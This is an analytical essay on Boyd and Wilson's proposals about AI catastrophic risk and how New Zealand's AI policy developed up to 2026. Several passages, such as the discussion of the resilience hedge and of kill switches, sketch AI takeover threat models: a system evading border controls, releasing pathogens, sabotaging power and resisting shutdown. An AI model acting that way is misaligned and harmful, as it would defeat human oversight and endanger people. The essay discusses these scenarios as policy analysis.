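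Autonomous weapons could cause violence and conflict if they malfunctioned or received a mistaken order. Boyd and Wilson compared this risk to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms took 9% off the Dow Jones share index in 30 minutes. Boyd had pointed out in his 2018 response that traders can recover from such a crash, but nobody can reverse an attack by a swarm of drones. In November 2026, after New Zealand and six other countries had proposed negotiations, governments at a UN conference agreed to begin drafting a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Cyber-attacks on power suppliers or weapons could also escalate into war. Dafoe described a more dangerous possibility, in which AI analyses satellite images and data from ocean sensors well enough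 to find nuclear submarines. A country whose submarines are no longer hidden cannot be sure of striking back, and its rival may be tempted to strike first.

AI could also make biological and nuclear threats worse. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold had won a contest for predicting protein shapes the first time it entered. Boyd and Wilson feared that similar tools would help people create a dangerous organism, by accident or on purpose. They imagined five scientists working for a year with machine learning and a device that makes biological material from digital instructions. The only probability they gave for this risk was a 2% chance of human extinction from engineered pandemics by 2100, which came from a 2008 survey and was not specific to AI. The nuclear dangers were cyber-attacks, fragile control systems and governments misjudging what a rival's AI could do.

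AGI might be dangerous even if it worked perfectly, because the company or state that built it could gain an advantage that nobody else could overcome. It might also pursue badly specified goals, a fault that Boyd and Wilson noted is technically difficult to avoid. If it could improve itself very quickly, people would have little time to correct the mistake.

They used "unknown risks" to mean unforeseen dangers from interactions between technology, society and the environment. They reasoned that because researchers had already found so many ways for AI to fail, there were probably others. That is plausible and supports their call for adaptable policy, but it gives officials nothing specific to prepare for.

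Of these six, a pandemic or nuclear war could plainly be a global catastrophe. A run of corrupted elections, however serious, would not normally kill a tenth of humanity or cost trillions of dollars, the thresholds Boyd and Wilson adopted a year later. It would become a global catastrophe only if it led to something like war or a lasting dictatorship across much of the world. Boyd and Wilson did not rank the six, and wrote that they did not know whether AI was the most important catastrophic risk, though it "could well be".

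### Five policy areas and a NZ$25 million budget

Boyd and Wilson borrowed a list of five obstacles from the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk: weak incentives for long-term policy, slow government, a poor culture of risk management, too little technical expertise and a failure of imagination. They believed that all five applied in New Zealand, but offered little evidence beyond a researcher's remark that it was unclear who in government was responsible for anticipating such problems. They recommended work in five areas:

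1. Argue for international cooperation. New Zealand should join the panel on AI that Canada and France were setting up on the model of the IPCC, and build on the Christchurch Call.
2. Create and pay for a public institution with clear responsibility for these risks.
3. Estimate the probability and harm of each risk, watch for signs of which scenario is unfolding, and rehearse the response in table-top exercises.
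4. Reduce the risks, for example by regulating some technologies, certifying developers, banning AI from impersonating people and doing safety research.
5. Invest in long-term foresight that covers AI together with other catastrophic risks.

The main proposal was a specialist public service unit with some independence, employing AI engineers, biotechnologists, historians, social scientists and ethicists. Staff could spend time at overseas research centres, including OpenAI, and bring back what they learned. This was a clear improvement on the 2017 article, in which Boyd and Wilson named no responsible agency and proposed no technical safety work. They still did not say whether DPMC, the foreign ministry or MBIE should host the unit. DPMC looks the best of these because it coordinates national security policy. MBIE had been trying to speed up the adoption of AI, so it would have had to host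 critics of its own work.

Boyd and Wilson suggested spending 0.01% of GDP, which they put at about NZ$25 million in the first year, on analysing AI and other catastrophic risks. That sum is slightly too low for the percentage. Scoop (2019) reported that New Zealand's annual GDP first reached NZ$300 billion in the June 2019 quarter, and 0.01% of that is NZ$30 million. A later figure in Scoop's *National Accounts (industry Production And Investment)*, NZ$307 billion for the year to March 2019, gives NZ$30.7 million. The error doesn't affect the argument.

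A bigger weakness is that they chose a share of GDP without estimating what the work would cost. If a specialist cost NZ$200,000 a year, NZ$25 million would pay for 125 of them, which is a large team for an initial study.

Their 2018 valuation put the country's future at about NZ$26 trillion (585 million life-years at NZ$45,000 each). As a rough check, spending NZ$25 million on the unit would be worthwhile at that value if it lowered the chance of an existential catastrophe by about one in a million, or about eight in a million if only people now alive count. The unit would therefore need to reduce the risk only slightly to justify its cost, and any help with lesser catastrophes would be a further benefit. However, the calculation cannot show that the unit would succeed, because nobody could measure a change that small.

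### Surveillance as a danger and a remedy

Boyd and Wilson warned that surveillance could lead to totalitarianism, but a few pages later they wrote that "some degree of intrusive surveillance" might be necessary to detect serious threats. They called this ironic. The two positions are compatible as long as the surveillance is narrow, such as inspecting laboratories that handle dangerous organisms rather than reading everyone's messages, and their examples were military uses of AI and biotechnology.

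Their own biological scenario makes narrow surveillance hard to maintain. Inspectors can visit every laboratory if only a few large ones can make a dangerous organism, but if any five scientists with the right software and equipment can do it in a year, inspectors would first have to find out which five are trying. That means watching many innocent people, and as the technology gets cheaper, this surveillance increasingly resembles the danger.

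Boyd and Wilson wanted human rights to be the benchmark for every measure against AI risk. That would exclude the worst abuses, but they did not say who would authorise the surveillance, how long it could last or who would oversee the people carrying it out. They objected to the totalitarian scenario because citizens could not monitor those watching them, and their own proposal needed to answer the same objection.

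### When AGI becomes pressing

Boyd and Wilson wrote that concerns about AGI were "not particularly pressing now". In the same passage they repeated the survey estimate of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and asked policymakers to agree when they would start thinking about the problem and what signals would make them act sooner.

It was reasonable in 2020 to say that no existing system was close to AGI. But 2040 was only 20 years away, and they had observed that coordinated responses take a long time, citing climate change, which was still far from solved more than 20 years after governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. By that reasoning, work on AGI should have started at once. Agreeing on signals was a good way to guard against being wrong about the date, but they named none, which was also an omission in Boyd's fire alarm.

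*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compared each system's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects.

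The Center for AI Safety, one of the organisations behind the index, reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, in results published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best score doubled about four times in 13 months, the kind of growth Boyd had illustrated with his jar of bacteria.

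Part of the rise is due to how the models were tested. In the July tests, a second AI agent reviewed the work like a demanding client and sent it back for correction, and Fable 5 had a budget of up to US$150 a project while its rivals had US$50. The index also leaves out physical work and projects that involve dealing with people, so even a perfect score would not amount to AGI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

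A warning signal can still be useful without measuring AGI exactly, as long as it changes early enough for a government to respond. If officials had agreed to begin serious work once AI could complete 10% of such projects, they would have had to start by July 2026. An annual review would have been too infrequent, since it could have found 2.5% one year and about 40% the next.

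## 2020 to 2026: language models, extinction risk and New Zealand's part in AI governance

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than three years after Boyd and Wilson wrote that AGI was not yet a pressing concern. Most of Boyd's views on the debate that followed appear in short, informal comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good with limited money. The comments contain little evidence, but they show how his thinking about AI fits with his work on nuclear war and pandemics.

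### Between bias and extinction

In June 2023, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio debated Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell over whether AI research poses an existential threat. Tegmark and Bengio argued that it does, and thought superhuman AI might arrive within 5 to 20 years, partly because of progress in language models. LeCun and Mitchell thought these models had fundamental limitations.

Boyd joined a forum discussion of the debate soon afterwards. He thought Tegmark and Bengio had watered down or omitted their key arguments, and he saw their opponents as defensive scientists who felt threatened by regulation. He also complained that people who warn of extinction still tended to go from an exponential curve to disaster without describing the steps in between.

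He wanted them to tell "middle ground stories" about how AI could lead to a catastrophe, and used nuclear weapons as his model. Nuclear weapons research does not by itself end humanity, but a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter, crop failures, famine, disease and further conflict. AI could likewise start a chain of events or make another danger worse. This argument does not depend on whether language models lead to AGI.

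Boyd also agreed with another commenter that governments would act to prevent losses far short of extinction. The death of even 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, would be an immense tragedy. He thought that if campaigners described one, three or ten ways AI could cause such a loss, governments might build institutions, regulate and fund research, and work on extinction could continue within that larger effort. In his view, talk of extinction alone "alienates too many people", while a focus on bias and injustice leaves out unlikely but extreme outcomes.

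This is plausible, but Boyd offered no evidence that such stories persuade better. Talk of extinction had already attracted attention. A month before the debate, more than 350 AI experts had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Boyd later co-wrote a briefing that cited it as a reason for New Zealand to act. Detailed stories can also make the risk look smaller. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has only about a 3% chance of happening. A sceptic could mistake that for the total risk, although many other scenarios might lead to the same result.

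In September 2023 Boyd urged forum members who thought AI was the most pressing issue to answer a United Nations call for papers on AI governance. He saw the call as a chance to put AI in the same category of global governance as biological and nuclear weapons. That month he also discussed AI and other catastrophes in a BusinessDesk podcast interview, *From runaway AI to nuclear war* (2023). He called for "resilience infrastructure" to help New Zealand cope if it lost its trading partners.

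Boyd was sceptical of some warnings about AGI. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published essays that forecast very rapid progress. Boyd agreed with a critic on the forum that the essays read like marketing, and suspected that Aschenbrenner had timed them to coincide with the launch of his AGI-focused investment firm. He thought people should read them alongside the work of sceptics such as Gary Marcus.

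### Resilience as a hedge

In a discussion of nuclear war in 2024 or 2025, Boyd suggested that many, and perhaps most, paths from AI to extinction run through another catastrophe, such as a pandemic, a war between great powers, or a collapse of infrastructure or food production. He therefore wanted "quite a bit more hedging" against those catastrophes, in case efforts to make AI safe failed.

A country can prepare for an AI disaster without knowing how AI will go wrong. A plan to close the border could keep out a dangerous virus whether it came from an animal or was designed with AI. Local biofuel would keep tractors running after a nuclear war, whatever had started the war. These preparations would be useful even if AI never caused a disaster. They might also prevent extinction, because humanity would survive if people on one well-prepared island did.

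Another forum user replied that essentially all paths from AI to catastrophe must run through something more concrete, because AI is a general-purpose technology. The user thought it better to compare the cost-effectiveness of specific measures than the size of broadly defined risks. This is a fair correction, because even if AI could cause a pandemic, preventing people from using it to design the virus might be a cheaper way to reduce the risk than spending more on pandemic defences.

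The most serious difficulty for Boyd's hedge is an AI system that resists human efforts. Unlike a virus, a sufficiently capable AI system could study a country's border controls and change its plans. It might release several pathogens, disable the tests for them, sabotage the power supply and then attack any replacement people had built. Islands would not protect people if it was deliberately looking for survivors. Boyd's earlier break-even figure for closing the border, about a 28% chance of success, came from a model of pandemic influenza and cannot be used to estimate the chances of success against such a system.

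*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, another contribution to the online debate, calls AI catastrophes "far more unrecoverable" than other global catastrophes. It also estimates that AI accounts for nearly half the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100. If both judgements are right, a country could prepare well for nuclear war and still be unprepared for the most likely catastrophe.

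The hedge's value therefore depends on which AI dangers are most likely. Nobody knows the real proportions, but if 60% of the risk came from misuse, accidents and wars, and resilience halved this part without reducing the risk from hostile AI systems, the total risk would fall by 30%. That would be a large benefit, though most of the danger would remain.

The hedge makes more sense for New Zealand than for the United States, which can regulate the companies that build the most capable systems. New Zealand has little influence over those companies, but it can decide how much fuel to store and when to close its border.

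### What parties and the public thought

In August 2023, two months before a general election, Wilson and colleagues at the University of Otago asked the five parties in Parliament what policies they had to make New Zealand more resilient to long-term catastrophic risks. They also asked whether each party would consider a law like the United States' 2022 Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. According to a later Adapt Research blog post, that act required an assessment of six threats: pandemics, climate change, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and AI.

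Only one party clearly favoured considering such a law, according to the Public Health Communication Centre's *Will NZ's Next Government Face Up To Future Catastrophic Risks?*, a summary of the results. Every party except National mentioned climate change, one mentioned pandemics and one mentioned cyber-attacks. The summary gives no example of a party raising AI. Wilson concluded that the parties did not see global catastrophic risks as a distinct category that needed a systematic approach.

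The survey shows what the parties chose to mention when asked a broad question, not necessarily what they would do in office. It also did not include New Zealand First, which was then outside Parliament but joined the National-led government after the election.

Voters were more supportive. Kerr, Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, reported a survey of 1,012 New Zealand adults conducted in 2024 and weighted to match the population by age, gender, education and ethnicity. Two of the results were:

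- 66% supported specific government plans for catastrophic risks such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics.
- 60% supported a dedicated commission or agency to monitor and report on these risks.

Between 8% and 15% were opposed, depending on the question, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure. Support rose with age, education and income, and its strongest predictor was trust in scientists. Support differed little by political orientation, gender or ethnicity. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about three percentage points, so the majorities are unlikely to be due to sampling error.

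In November 2025 Boyd and Wilson reported that support for institutional reforms ranged from 56% to 63%. That range includes the 60% support for an agency but not the 66% figure, perhaps because the latter concerned plans rather than institutions.

The survey is weaker evidence about AI. Kerr and colleagues list runaway AI among the risks that concern them, but the examples in the question about plans were nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Someone who wants a plan for nuclear war may not believe an AI catastrophe could happen. The reported questions also didn't mention cost, and it is easier to support an agency than to support paying NZ$25 million a year for one. A separate 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos for the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) provides better evidence on technology. According to Kerr and colleagues, it found overwhelming support for holding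 the government responsible for managing threats from emerging technologies, though that category is much wider than AI.

Kerr and colleagues proposed citizens' assemblies and focus groups to learn why a quarter of people were undecided. That would help, especially if participants had to choose between catastrophe planning and something else they valued. Kerr and colleagues disclosed that they used ChatGPT to condense their research article into a summary, then checked and developed the text.

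### AI in the 2025 hazards briefing and article

Every three years, New Zealand government departments must publish a long-term insights briefing, a report on future trends and risks prepared independently of ministers. In August 2025 DPMC and the Ministry for the Environment released a draft briefing on resilience to hazards. It covered earthquakes, tsunamis, local volcanoes, severe weather and solar storms, and argued for spending more on reducing risk before disasters happen.

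In *New government document on hazards*, Wilson, Kerr and Boyd (2025) welcomed that argument but identified four major omissions: AI catastrophes, nuclear war, volcanic eruptions large enough to block sunlight around the world, and pandemics more extreme than those the draft considered. They noted that the officials had recognised AI's possible benefits for managing risk but had not dealt adequately with the catastrophes it might cause.

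Their examples included robot armies, cyber-attacks and interference with nuclear control systems. They added that some groups of experts considered AI catastrophes more likely than other major types, and that AI might take over human societies by engineering several pandemics at once. They asked the government to promote international treaties on AI with like-minded countries, and to build protection against cyber-attacks and AI-generated misinformation.

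The draft did discuss cyber risks, dependence on a few semiconductor suppliers and how one hazard can set off another, and any report on hazards has to limit its scope. But officials can leave AI catastrophe to another department only if some department is responsible for it, and Boyd and Wilson had been asking since 2020 who was responsible. Their response to the draft also shows that resilience is a limited hedge, because several simultaneous engineered pandemics would be much harder to keep out than one.

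Boyd and Wilson developed the criticism in *Policy Quarterly* that November. Their article lists AI among 14 stresses, alongside climate change, economic inequality, dependence on a few food exporters and rivalry between great powers. In their model, stresses build up until a trigger, such as a volcanic eruption or a war, turns them into a crisis that spreads from one system to another. New Zealand's greatest weakness in almost every case is the loss of trade.

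The possible harms from AI that they listed were sudden failures of electricity, communications, transport and finance, loss of people's ability to make decisions, and irreversible changes such as totalitarian surveillance. Their suggested responses were:

- research on how AI is transforming society and how to make it safe
- rules for governing AI
- human oversight of critical systems, with "kill switches"
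- investment in domestic technology
- infrastructure built in separate modules, so that everything does not fail together
- use of AI itself to find solutions

The modules are the most practical of these, because they help against accidents, cyber-attacks and solar storms alike. A kill switch is useful only with a backup. If operators turn off an AI that runs the electricity grid, they need another way to run the grid and staff who remember how. A kill switch also works only if the AI does not resist, and in the hardest cases it would.

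AI was a smaller part of the argument than in 2020. In their abstract, Boyd and Wilson named conflict, large volcanic eruptions and bioengineered pandemics, but not AI, as the global hazards that New Zealand needed to add to its planning. This follows from Boyd's view that AI usually does its worst damage through other catastrophes. It also gives officials less guidance about AI itself, since the 14 stresses include one short list of AI measures and no indication of which should come first.

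### Summits and statements

In June 2020 New Zealand became a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, the Canadian and French panel that Boyd and Wilson had urged it to join that February. There is no available evidence that their article influenced the decision, and Canada and France had been planning the partnership since 2018. The partnership brought experts together for projects on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, so it was not quite the IPCC equivalent that Boyd and Wilson had wanted.

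In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in Britain and agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most advanced AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. New Zealand did not attend, which may be because it had held an election two weeks earlier and had not yet formed a government.

New Zealand joined the declaration in 2024 and, in May that year, also supported the ministerial statement from the next summit, in Seoul. Ministers there agreed to work on thresholds at which the risks from an AI system would become severe, for example because it could help people make biological weapons or could evade human oversight. These thresholds resemble the advance warning signals that Boyd and Wilson had asked for in 2020, though the ministers did not say what each government would do once a system crossed one.

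New Zealand signed another statement in Paris in February 2025, which the United States and United Kingdom declined to sign. It was mainly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable, and much less about catastrophe. None of the three documents is legally binding, but by signing the Bletchley Declaration New Zealand had acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. That makes the gap in the hazards draft a year later harder to defend.

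New Zealand did contribute expertise. It was among the 30 countries represented on the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, a review of research that comes closer than the Global Partnership to an IPCC for AI. Peter Gluckman, the former chief science adviser, and Hema Sridhar led the writing of an International Science Council guide to help governments evaluate AI and other fast-moving technologies, according to *NZ researchers drive work on international AI framework* from Koi Tū, the think tank that Gluckman directs. A small country can do this kind of work well because the work depends more on respected researchers than on large AI companies.

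### The 2025 AI strategy and its critics

In July 2025 the government published MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence: Investing with Confidence*, which was meant to encourage businesses to adopt AI. Shane Reti, the science and technology minister, wrote in the foreword that "the future is AI-powered", and disclosed that officials had used AI to help write the document.

The government favoured light regulation and did not propose a separate AI law. It argued that New Zealand's existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and human rights already applied to AI, and that uncertainty and extra rules could discourage firms from using it. This is partly convincing. Discrimination law applies to a bank's decisions about customers whether a clerk or an algorithm makes them. New Zealand also buys most of its AI from abroad, so strict local rules might delay useful products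 without changing how American and Chinese companies build them.

Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer at Victoria University of Wellington, doubted that the promise of billions of dollars in growth could be justified. Lensen (2025), in *New AI strategy is long on ‘economic opportunity’*, placed New Zealand among the most relaxed nations on AI regulation. He preferred the European Union's approach, which sets rules according to risk. The EU bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their daily behaviour. Systems used in employment or transport infrastructure need risk assessments and human oversight, while most other applications face very little red tape. He argued that this approach would hardly affect productivity unless a company was doing something risky, and that the 66% of New Zealanders who were nervous about AI might think some delay worthwhile.

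Lensen also helped write an open letter calling for regulation, and told the Science Media Centre that the EU's law was a good starting point. By February 2026 the letter had more than 800 public signatories, according to The Spinoff's *Flight of the Conchords and AI*.

The critics have the better argument about everyday harms. Existing law is usually enforced after someone complains, and a job applicant cannot complain about a biased algorithm if she does not know that one rejected her. Risk assessments could catch the problem earlier.

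They would do less about the catastrophes in Boyd and Wilson's 2020 article, because many of those would begin with systems that nobody had sold or used in New Zealand. The EU also regulates developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but it has a market that large companies are reluctant to leave. New Zealand would have much more influence by joining other countries in adopting compatible rules than by writing its own.

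### Proposals and government action

| What Boyd and Wilson proposed | What the government did |
|---|---|
| New policy on bias, media manipulation, autonomy, economic disruption and security (2017) | Published a voluntary charter for government algorithms in 2020, then relied mainly on existing law in the 2025 strategy |
| A leading role in global AI governance (2017) | Missed the Bletchley summit in 2023, then joined the Bletchley and Seoul statements in 2024 and the Paris statement in 2025 |
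| Membership of the Canadian and French panel on AI (2020) | Became a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020 |
| A specialist public unit for catastrophic risks, including AI (2020) | Had not met the request by late 2025, when they were still calling for a dedicated institution |
| Estimates of the probability and harm of each AI risk (2020) | Did not deal adequately with AI catastrophes in the 2025 draft hazards briefing, in the view of Wilson and colleagues |

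The government did most where it could join efforts that other countries had already organised. It was more active on autonomous weapons, an issue Boyd had raised in 2018, and helped propose the negotiations at the United Nations.

The largest gap was the lack of a specialist unit. In 2025 Boyd and Wilson suggested a chief risk officer or a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, who would cover AI as well as war, pandemics and volcanoes. A commissioner answering to Parliament could criticise ministers more freely than a unit inside DPMC or MBIE, but would still need staff who understood AI well enough to recognise a serious warning.
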